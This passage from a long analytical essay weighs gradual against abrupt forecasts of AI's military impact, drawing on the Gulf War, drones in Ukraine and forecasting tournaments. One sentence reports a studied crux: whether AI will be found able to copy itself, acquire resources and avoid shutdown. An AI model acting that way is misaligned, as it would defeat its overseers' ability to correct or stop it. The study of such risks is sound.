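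Biddle first considers whether air power had won the war before the ground attack. Six weeks of bombing destroyed nearly half of Iraq's tanks in the area, but about 2,000 survived. Many conscripts gave up at once, while units of the elite Republican Guard and some regular armored divisions fought back with at least 600 tanks, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

Better ground weapons alone can't explain the result either. The Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though they mostly used M60A1s from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights that let the Army's newer M1A1s see through darkness and dust. The M60A1 was also an older design than the T-72s in Iraq's best units, so a lead measured in years can be a poor guide to who will win. Biddle adds that American units with M1A1s usually lost mock battles in the Mojave Desert to a highly skilled training force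 that simulated T-72s, although that force fought on the same ground repeatedly, which probably exaggerated its advantage.

Other armies have fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so one-sidedly, so incompetence alone does not explain the defeat. In Biddle's view, advanced weapons made ordinary mistakes catastrophic. For example, the Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand, which marked their positions and could not stop a modern shell. A Western army would have dug the tanks into the ground. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming.

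Both errors mattered at the Battle of 73 Easting. On February 26, 1991, part of an American cavalry regiment attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Nine American tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. Researchers and the Army later simulated the battle on a computer and reran it with different assumptions. The full American force in the simulation had 68 armored vehicles.

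| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |

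When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, using the same technology with which they had won so easily. American skill mattered too. When the Americans arrived in a straggling line instead of a tight formation, they lost more than 25 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. Biddle warns that simulation is not reality, and these runs cover only one small battle. But the results fit the other evidence, including the Marines' success with old tanks.

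### If a technological lead needs an unskilled opponent

On Biddle's account, a 20-year lead has no fixed military value. An army with that lead could destroy one opponent with almost no losses and suffer ruinous losses against another. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then also depend on the rival making serious mistakes, because an attacker that loses 70 percent of its vehicles does not have a decisive advantage, however old its enemy's equipment is.

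The leader would also have to judge the rival's skill before the war. In 1990 even the best published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. The forecasters erred on the side of caution, but someone who relied on the Gulf War to predict a war against China could underestimate casualties.

China has had since the Gulf War in 1991 to prepare. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that Chinese military documents mention the need for better personnel, but their main lesson is that the services must fight together, an idea tied to American talk of a technological revolution in war. If China's army has neglected training as a result, it may be more vulnerable than its equipment would lead one to expect. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of its skill.

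Biddle also gives an argument for the abrupt-change side. In his simulations, correcting one Iraqi mistake made almost no difference, because the Americans could exploit the other. He concludes that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defense must be. At some point, no human army could defend itself well enough. A tank crew in 1991 could survive by digging in, but that would not protect it from a small drone that can fly into the hole.

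Technology can also cause an enemy to make mistakes. Iraqi crews had learned from coalition air strikes to leave their tanks and run for shelter whenever explosions started. When the ground attack came without warning, many of those tanks were empty. An AI that hacked a well-trained army's radios or imitated its commanders might cause similar mistakes.

Biddle's evidence therefore can't show what would happen if one side were 50 years ahead, and he said that future weapons might change the relationship he had found. But his evidence does show that the Gulf War is a bad way to estimate the value of a smaller lead. With a lead of 20 or 30 years, the outcome would depend on whether a skilled opponent still had any equivalent of digging in.

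The Gulf War differs from Aschenbrenner's forecast in other ways too. He says the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers. Biddle finds that it clearly had more troops in the area overall, though not in many of the important battles. The coalition also had more than five months to assemble its forces without Iraqi interference, and China would probably not allow an enemy that much time.

### What each case supports and assumes

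The table compares the analogies with the six premises of the abrupt-change argument.

| Analogy | What it supports | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A crash program can bypass ordinary institutions, and one new weapon can quickly become usable force (premises 4 and 5) | That AI produces a distinct weapon, and that a monopoly on it would bring more than it did in 1945–1949 |
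| Electricity | Institutions delay the use of a general-purpose technology, against premise 5, but the leader can stay ahead for decades (premise 3) | That AI will not do much of the reorganizing itself, which amounts to rejecting a strong form of premise 2 |
| Conquistadors | A small force can turn a modest advantage into conquest without new factories (premise 4) | That the rival is divided and cannot catch up in time (premise 3) |
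| Gulf War | A technological lead can become decisive force against an opponent that makes serious mistakes (premise 4) | That AI creates a lead of decades and the leader keeps it (premises 2 and 3), and that the rival is unskilled |

None of the four analogies supports the first premise, that AGI arrives soon, or the second, that AI will automate research, because none of the technologies involved did research. Both sides have to argue for or against automated research from evidence about AI itself.

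The analogies also don't support the sixth premise. Japan, Russia in 1914, the Aztecs, the Incas and Iraq all lacked nuclear weapons, so none of their defeats shows that a technological lead could disarm a country that has them.

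## How each side reads the war in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine is in one respect a closer test than any of these four cases, because both armies use AI. Gradualists and people who expect abrupt change mostly agree on what has happened since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. They disagree about whether it shows that an army can absorb a new technology within months, or that a technology can spread through two armies without helping either win.

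### The shared facts and their sources

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026) gives a reported total of 4 million drones made in Ukraine in 2025. Most were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using the drone's camera. An essay from the Hoover Institution puts Ukraine's use at 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year. Zagorodnyuk is a former Ukrainian defense minister, and both numbers probably come from Ukrainian officials, who have good reason to advertise their industry, so the agreement between them is only weak confirmation.

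Estimates of what the drones destroy vary much more. Zagorodnyuk credits drone units, which make up a fifth of Ukraine's force, with over 80 percent of enemy casualties. RealClearHistory's *Military Revolutions in History* (2025) cites estimates of 60 to 70 percent without naming their source. Treston Wheat and David Kirichenko, in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), cite Ukrainian assessments that drones cause about 80 percent of Russia's equipment losses. But Layton Mandle, in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2025), says that FPV drones reportedly destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and mostly hit ones that a mine or missile has already stopped.

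Part of this gap arises because analysts can credit the same loss to different weapons. If a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it, one analyst can credit the mine and another the drone. Drone crews also film their strikes, while gunners rarely see whom their shells hit, so drones may get too much credit. But even the lower casualty estimate would make drones the deadliest weapon of the war in 2025.

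The front has moved slowly. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, estimates that Russia gained less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to take the rest. The institute checks its maps against published video and satellite images, so its figures are more reliable than either army's claims. Even a slow advance can hurt the defender. Illya Sekirin writes in the same Modern War Institute issue that Ukraine entered 2026 on the defensive, having lost most of the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad.

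AI does less of the fighting than one might expect from the number of drones. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute describes a battle that algorithms dictate at machine speed, but Zagorodnyuk writes that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often disappoint, and that much of the intelligence behind the drones "is still human". In July 2025, Auterion promised Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits, enough for less than 1 percent of that year's drone output. Other companies make guidance systems too, so the share of drones with AI guidance is probably higher. Adam Ropelewski, also writing for the Modern War Institute, knows of no evidence that any country has used an AI weapon without a human in the loop.

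### Biddle's comparison with the World Wars

Biddle made the best-known gradualist case about Ukraine in his Foreign Affairs essay "Back in the Trenches" (2023). He reasons that if new weapons had transformed war, results such as tank losses and ground gained would have changed, so he compares the first phase of the war with the two World Wars.

| Measure | World Wars | Ukraine, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
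| Tanks lost, as a share of those at the start | Germany: 113 percent in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944 | Russia: 50 to 96 percent; Ukraine: at least 51 percent |
| Aircraft lost, as a share of those at the start | Germany: 251 percent in 1943 | Russia: about 4 percent; Ukraine: over a third |
| Casualties per 100 artillery rounds | About 2 in the First, 3 in the Second | About 8 |

The low figure for Russian tanks counts losses that researchers confirmed from photographs, and the high one is Ukraine's claim.

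Biddle attributes these results to the way armies adapt. A single volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out a company of 100 soldiers bunched together in the open on a 200-yard front. If the same company spreads out over 1,000 yards, it might lose less than 10 percent. Armies have been spreading out like this for more than a century. By 1991, a force the size of Napoleon's at Waterloo covered about 3,000 times as much ground.

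He also denies that new weapons have produced a uniform stalemate. Russia took more than 42,000 square miles in the first month, and Ukraine retook 2,300 square miles around Kharkiv that September. Other attacks gained almost nothing. As in both World Wars, attackers broke through where defenses were shallow and short of reserves, often without any advantage in equipment.

The artillery figures support Biddle's argument least. Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), his summary of the essay, calls the increase incremental because it fits a steady rise of 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. But the rate in Ukraine, eight casualties per hundred rounds, is four times the rate in the First World War. It also depends on Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties and on Biddle's assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of them.

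### What has changed since 2023

By 2025, Ukrainians were crediting drones with roughly the same share of Russian casualties that Biddle had attributed to artillery. The categories overlap, because drones also find targets for artillery. But if both estimates are roughly right, the war's main weapon changed in about two years.

Biddle's method still gives a gradualist answer when applied to drones. Ukraine claimed that about 1,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded each day in 2025. If that claim is accurate, and if drones caused 80 percent of those casualties and Ukraine used 9,000 drones a day, then there were about nine casualties per hundred drones, almost the same as Biddle's figure for shells.

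Price makes a bigger difference. Biddle notes that a guided artillery shell costs $100,000, too much to spend on two soldiers in a foxhole even if a drone has found them. Spreading out protects soldiers partly because small groups aren't worth such an expensive shell. But an FPV drone can cost $500, according to a former American general and a former Google chief executive whom James Wirtz quotes in Military Strategy Magazine (2025). At that price, two soldiers are worth attacking, so spreading out protects them less than it used to.

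Later events also weaken Biddle's point about breakthroughs, since all his examples of rapid advance in Ukraine come from 2022. The Marine Corps Association's *Prospects for Ukraine in 2024–2027* finds "little to no movement" after that year's counteroffensives, despite repeated attempts. Zagorodnyuk thinks this is because drones usually destroy massed troops before they reach enemy ground forces. Russia now often attacks with groups of only a few soldiers.

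One later case favors Biddle. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, where the defenses were thin, and claimed about 1,000 square kilometers within a week. Russia later drove the Ukrainians out, but a quick advance had still been possible despite drones. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, suggest a similar reading, recalling Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry. Drones may look so dominant partly because neither army has been good at large coordinated attacks.

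Much of the argument over a drone "revolution" comes from using different tests, so Zagorodnyuk and Biddle can both be right. Zagorodnyuk thinks Ukraine is seeing a revolution in military affairs, by which he means that new technology has led to new ways of fighting and forced lasting changes in how armies organize themselves. Biddle looks for a sharp change in the results of the fighting. Soldiers who move in groups of three under constant surveillance are fighting in a new way, but if their army still gains ground at the pace of 1916, the results have not changed.

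Gradualists also point out that people have announced such revolutions too early in the past. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* lists six inventions. In Biddle's view, military thinkers of the day overestimated their effect on war. But the six include the machine gun and the airplane, so a technology can fall short of early expectations and still change war a great deal.

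### How quickly cheap autonomy spread

People who expect abrupt change can point to how fast Ukraine learned. Its wartime defense minister Oleksii Reznikov once dismissed the Mavic, a small Chinese camera drone, as a "wedding drone" that the military did not order. Soldiers and volunteers used Mavics anyway. Wheat and Kirichenko write that Ukraine sped up its shift to cheap drones after American aid declined in late 2023, and two years later it was making millions of them a year. By comparison, American shell production took four years to rise 2.6-fold.

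According to Zagorodnyuk, Ukrainian units now change their designs within months, weeks or sometimes days. Many have their own workshops and stocks of parts, and good ideas spread between them through personal contacts and messaging apps. Ukrainian soldiers largely worked around the procurement system instead of waiting for it to be reformed. Proponents of the abrupt-change argument expect a state with AGI to do the same.

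Joshi told Schneider that, according to Ukrainian operators, average FPV pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while pilots in elite units could reach 70 to 75 percent. When AI steered the drone through the last few hundred meters, or in some cases the last 2 kilometers, the hit rate was above 80 percent. If these figures are right, an average pilot needs five to seven ordinary drones for each hit but only about 1.25 guided ones. A guided drone could therefore cost up to four times as much as an ordinary one and still cost less per hit.

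The same figures show that AI guidance is only slightly better than an elite pilot. It mainly gives that skill to people with about 30 minutes of training. Joshi thought this would matter a lot to Europe's small armies, which have few reserves to replace the soldiers they would lose at the start of a war.

Joshi's figures are secondhand, from pilots and from companies that build the guidance systems. Independent figures exist for FPV drones without AI guidance. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former member of a drone team in Ukraine, counted hits on 43 percent of his team's flights. Joshi's range for average pilots therefore seems a little low. Nobody seems to have published an independent hit rate for drones with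 AI guidance. If the true rates were 40 percent without guidance and 80 percent with it, guidance would double the number of hits instead of quadrupling it.

Gradualists can reply that this rapid adoption took a long time to prepare. Horowitz told Schneider that the case for using autonomy against jamming had been obvious for decades. Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into one picture, grew out of work that began in 2014, eight years before its use boomed. Countries that only watched the fighting also learned much more slowly. Wheat and Kirichenko think Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenia in 2020 should have warned Western armies, but most analysts treated it as a local success against weak defenses. Fear of defeat seems to have sped up adoption more than the technology did.

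### Jamming, hacking and countermeasures

New weapons have lost their advantage quickly in Ukraine. The United States supplied HIMARS, a launcher for long-range guided rockets, in June 2022, and by the following summer Russia was routinely jamming the satellite signals that the rockets use. Both sides also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. During the fighting around Kursk, Russia responded with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. AI guidance also counters jamming, because the drone no longer needs its pilot at the end of its flight. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink satellite internet for controlling long-range drones.

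Wirtz cites the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote in 1996 that what worked yesterday might fail tomorrow "precisely because it worked yesterday". Mandle adds that Russia built up its own drone force once it saw what Ukraine's could do, which reduced Ukraine's early advantage. This is evidence against the third premise of the abrupt-change argument, that the leader keeps its lead long enough to use it.

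Countermeasures in Ukraine came quickly partly because the two sides were evenly matched. Suppose each army introduces a new weapon or tactic every three months, and its enemy needs three months to counter it. Each army then has about one uncountered advantage at any time. If AI let one army introduce a new weapon or tactic every week while its enemy still needed three months to counter each one, that army would have about 13. It would also have to get each new weapon to its troops within a week, which is realistic for a software update but not for a new aircraft. Fast countermeasures therefore support gradualism only as long as both sides innovate at similar speeds.

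Hacking has mattered less than many people expected before the invasion. On the first day, an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. Ukraine restored many of its communications with Starlink. In April 2022, defenders stopped an attempt to cut power with malicious software. Russia has used missiles and drones to keep Ukrainian cities dark. In December 2023, hackers cut off service to the roughly 24 million customers of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, but the company restored it within days.

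This fits Gartzke's argument that cyber damage is temporary and helps mainly when an army can exploit it. Russia had practice from years of attacking Ukrainian networks, and a motive because it was planning an invasion. But those attacks also gave Ukraine years of practice in defense, and Western companies helped. Less is publicly known about spying, which may have been more useful to both sides than sabotage. People who expect superhuman hacking can fairly say that Russia had to rely on a limited number of human experts, but they can't cite Ukraine as a case in which hacking nearly decided a war.

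### Why a transformed front can stay where it is

A new weapon that makes both armies more lethal may change how every soldier lives and moves without giving either army an advantage. In Lanchester's model, if both sides become twice as effective, the same side wins with the same share of its force left, and the battle is shorter. In practice, soldiers disperse and dig in, so the battle may not be shorter. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls drone swarms a tactical revolution but doubts that aerial drones will remain decisive, because defenses are developing so fast.

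Mandle goes further and argues that drones have not affected strategic outcomes at all. This seems too strong. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and drones have helped it hold most of its territory. Preventing a defeat is a strategic outcome, though a very different one from disarming a rival. Ukraine had already saved Kyiv in 2022, before it had drones in large numbers, so they aren't the only reason it has avoided defeat.

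The clearest strategic effects occurred away from the front. Ukraine's naval drones have restricted Russia's fleet, and Wheat and Kirichenko describe a reported case in which drone boats costing about $300,000 each shot down two fighters worth around $50 million each. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and destroyed some of its long-range bombers. Those aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, so the raid looks like a very small version of the disarming strike that Aschenbrenner imagines, but it did not hit Russia's missile submarines or land-based missiles. Wirtz attributes the raid's success more to ingenuity and daring than to the drones.

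Analysts have drawn opposite lessons from the 2026 war with Iran. Zagorodnyuk emphasizes that cheap Iranian drones hit bases and infrastructure across the Middle East, and that shooting them down often cost far more than the drones did. An essay from the Hoover Institution acknowledges the costly damage but argues that American airpower did the most to degrade Iran's arsenal, and that only aircraft, carriers and air bases can regularly deliver large payloads at long range. The two accounts are compatible, because cheap drones let the weaker side impose heavy costs even though the stronger side's expensive, older types of equipment did the most damage.

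### Whether narrow AI can tell us about AGI

The AI in a Ukrainian drone recognizes a target and steers toward it, but it does not design the next drone or plan a campaign, so the war provides no evidence about whether AI will automate research. Neither army has had the kind of lead that the abrupt-change view predicts. Ukraine and Russia have been months apart in particular technologies, with each ahead in some, and neither has faced an enemy with weapons 20 years more advanced than its own.

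The war mainly shows how people turn a technology into military force. A country that fears for its survival can adopt a cheap weapon within months if it can buy the parts commercially and its engineers can talk to the troops every day. If an AGI designed such weapons, they might spread through an army just as quickly, but a new submarine would have none of these advantages.

AGI could speed up the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine when units are waiting for new software, but it would help much less when they are waiting for motors, explosives or reports on how the last version performed. Mandle also notes that millions of drones have not made up for the shortage of soldiers in either army, because people still have to hold ground.

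Mandle makes an exception for swarms of drones that need no human control. He thinks they would be revolutionary, because they would be too fast for any defense with a person in charge. Such swarms might not require AGI, so even a firm skeptic about today's drones could expect abrupt change before AGI arrives. Horowitz is less sure that armies will want swarms, because drones that coordinate have to exchange signals, which an enemy can jam or hack. He suggests that one person might instead oversee about 50 weapons that each find their own way through the last 2 kilometers without communicating.

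## How training, methods and incentives shape each side's estimates

Defense analysts and AI-risk researchers draw opposite forecasts from the war in Ukraine even when they agree on almost all the facts, partly because they learned to forecast in different ways. Defense analysts usually look at how long armed forces took to absorb earlier weapons, while AI-risk researchers usually look at how fast AI is improving and ask what would follow if it kept improving at that rate.

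### One question, two methods

How soon AI will run the defense of an American aircraft carrier and its escorts depends on what "run" means. The Navy's Aegis system, which entered service in 1983, already has a mode in which it fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Here, "run" means that AI decides what to shoot at, and with what, throughout a six-month wartime deployment.

A defense analyst would look for comparable programs and might start with GAO's 11-year average for major weapons. The Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and planned to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). If the Navy started a program in 2027, the analyst would therefore expect the first ships to have the new system in about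 2038. Experience would also support a slow estimate. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard, so admirals would probably want long trials before they let software make such decisions.

This answer depends heavily on the choice of precedent. Project Maven's software reached analysts in eight months, which would give a date of 2028. The method's typical error is to assume that a new technology will only do the old job somewhat better. Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security, told Danzig on ChinaTalk that defense and intelligence officials would tell him AI was going to be a very big deal, then name one process that it might speed up by 30 percent. Danzig remembered his law firm deciding that the personal computer would be great for word processing.

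An AI-risk researcher might start with METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 a preview of Claude Mythos had a horizon of just over three hours at 80 percent reliability, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the horizon doubled every six months, it would reach the length of an eight-hour watch in early 2027 and that of a six-month deployment, about 4,300 hours around the clock, in mid-2031. Both dates would be earlier in a growth model in which AI speeds up AI research.

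Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks such extrapolations give an "illusion of precision". The carrier example supports him, since using the length of a deployment instead of a watch moves the date by more than four years. METR also measured software tasks, and nobody knows whether fighting off missiles is as hard for AI as a software task of the same length. Even 80 percent reliability would be far too low, because a carrier group with an 80 percent chance of surviving each attack would have only a 51 percent chance of surviving three.

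The trend also leaves out how long the Navy takes to hand a job over, which is what the precedents estimate. It estimates only when AI could do the job. AI could be good enough in 2031 and still not be in charge until 2038, or until 2042 if the Navy waited until AI was good enough before starting a program. Scenarios such as "AI 2027" do include governments and their decisions, but each event that a writer adds makes a scenario more vivid and less likely to happen exactly as described.

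Extrapolating a slow trend can be just as misleading. Generous and colleagues consider an analyst in the 2010s forecasting how well computers would predict the shapes of proteins. Accuracy on the hardest proteins had risen from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, programs would have matched laboratory measurements in the 2070s, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came close to doing so in 2020. The analyst would have wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better method. But Generous and colleagues chose this example because AI had succeeded, so it can't show how often such breakthroughs happen.

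### How forecasters have done so far

A fairer test scores forecasts that people made before they knew the results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

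The same forecasters were too optimistic about machinery. The median expert predicted that industrial plants would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group had expected. These are only a few questions, but they suggest that people making military forecasts could underestimate both how soon software will improve and how long equipment will take.

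Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the short-run questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so a reader can't use this record to decide which side to trust about the 2030s.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In 2026 the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter on the post replied that the set had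 only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest. But the panel was also surprised on a different measure. In spring 2026 its median expert expected METR's 80 percent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's median date for AGI is too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts predict much slower progress than AI company leaders do when they warn of imminent superintelligence, so the truth could easily lie between the two. The same evidence is a weaker guide to how fast militaries will change, because a panel can underestimate test scores and still be right about how long organizations take to use what the tests measure.

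Defense analysts' forecasts are harder to score because few include probabilities and dates. The closest evidence is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that experts began making in 1988. On some types of question, the experts did better than simple base rates even 25 years ahead, although they were much less accurate at that range than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Knowledge of a field therefore helps with some long forecasts, but it is unclear whether it helps when the technology is changing quickly.

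### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether long discussion brings the two kinds of forecaster closer to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

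The participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. In this study, a crux was a question, usually one that would be resolved by 2030, whose answer would change their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the best four.

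The two groups hardly converged. The median skeptic moved from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant moved from 25 percent to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of the public and political response to GPT-4, not the skeptics' arguments, by their own account. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, read material on AI risk beforehand and questioned outside experts, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result. Each group could also summarize the other's arguments well.

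One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant by 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The reduction is small because it averages over both possible answers, and because even a large change for a skeptic is small in absolute terms. In one of their examples, a skeptic's estimate would rise from 1 percent to 3.4 percent if a finding with a 20 percent chance occurred, and fall to 0.4 percent if it did not.

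The result is less surprising than it looks because, as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) points out, the two groups would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to close most of the gap.

Longer-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

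The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants gave more weight to the extinction of many large animals after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived, and to theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous AI.

The study didn't cover how fast AI would change armed forces, and superforecasters aren't defense analysts. The researchers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between typical members of the two communities may be smaller. But the findings suggest that gradualists and abrupt-change theorists would still disagree even if they agreed on a date for AGI. The abrupt-change argument has six premises, and the skeptics distrusted arguments with many premises. The pace of military change should still be easier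 to debate than extinction, because people can watch a navy adopt a system and revise their estimates afterward.

Participants in each group also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. If defense analysts are similar, a few respected colleagues who changed sides might persuade more of them than another essay from an AI company. People may reasonably infer that colleagues who change their minds have learned something new, so following them need not be blind conformity.

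### Who gains from each forecast

Danzig compares a bureaucracy to an AI model whose built-in weights shape its decisions. The Army gives most weight to land warfare and the Navy to the sea, but no service exists mainly to fight in cyberspace, so he thinks the Pentagon undervalues it in budgets and promotions. In business, new firms can replace old ones, but a country's navy faces no such competition at home. An admiral who has spent 30 years on carriers, or a contractor with decades of maintenance work ahead, therefore has reason to prefer a forecast in which carriers stay useful. Scholars also have reputations to protect. Horowitz has argued since 2010 that adoption often matters more than invention, and a sudden AI-driven victory would cast some doubt on that theory.

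Defense organizations can also gain from alarm about AI. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), an essay for Perry World House, argues that contractors and acquisition offices building expensive AI weapons benefit from the prospect of China or Russia winning a race to superintelligence. Generous and his co-authors, who are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that America's planned forces cannot preserve its security against AI. They recommend a large new effort to explore AI threats, and national laboratories like theirs would be natural hosts for it.

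AI companies need enormous investments, which gives them a reason to promise abrupt change. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that spending on American data centers will total $3 trillion by 2029. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that companies may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". Lindsay adds that safety rules could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

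But a company that sells software to banks, or fears nationalization, may want officials to regard AI as a normal product. OpenAI's mixed messages about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI could appeal both to people who want a revolutionary technology and to those who prefer an ordinary one.

Funders and research institutes devoted to catastrophic risk would lose much of their purpose if AI turned out to be unexceptional. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky concluded, perhaps correctly, that no mainstream field had the relevant expertise, but this meant relying on the judgment of people who were already worried.

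Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the adversarial collaboration and recommended some of its concerned participants. It also employs Binder, who predicts an industrial explosion. The funding did not produce a favorable result, since the collaboration found that the concerned side had persuaded almost nobody. Funding may have more influence over which questions people study than over what they find. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey of security practitioners, had more reason to ask about loss of control than about missile production.

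### Whether motives discredit a forecast

Lindsay cites these incentives in a broader attack on talk of AGI, which he compares to religious prophecy, with a godlike machine, a chosen few and an approaching end of the world. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, because he thinks AI cannot care about anything or make the commitments that human judgment requires. He expects AI to help with observing, predicting and shooting in war, while people continue to supply goals and values.

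Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more concerned with the forecasts' effects. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the power of AI companies. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations use speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year. They think technologists should only estimate risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much is acceptable.

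Hegseth's preference for speed over perfect alignment fits this criticism well. The criticism is less fair to safety organizations as a group, because many, including the Future of Life Institute, want AI to advance more slowly. Khlaaf and West also identify how a forecast of abrupt change could be partly self-fulfilling. If a government alarmed by the forecast drops safety tests, the adoption lag shrinks, but the army may receive weapons that fail in battle.

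Someone who profits from an argument can still be right. Binder's employer has no effect on the government tables he used, and the strength of Lindsay's claim about judgment does not depend on how rich AI companies are. The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big bang, low bar* in reply to critics who dismiss existential risk from AI as hypothetical or quasi-religious. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A defense ministry could therefore prepare for abrupt change while thinking it improbable, but Price's argument does not show that such change is likely.

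Motive matters more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind Amdahl's law, but almost nobody outside Anthropic can check how much its models speed up its engineers, and almost nobody outside the Navy can check how quiet its submarines are. Motive also affects which results people publish, and readers can't correct for that without seeing the unpublished results.

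### What each side cannot see

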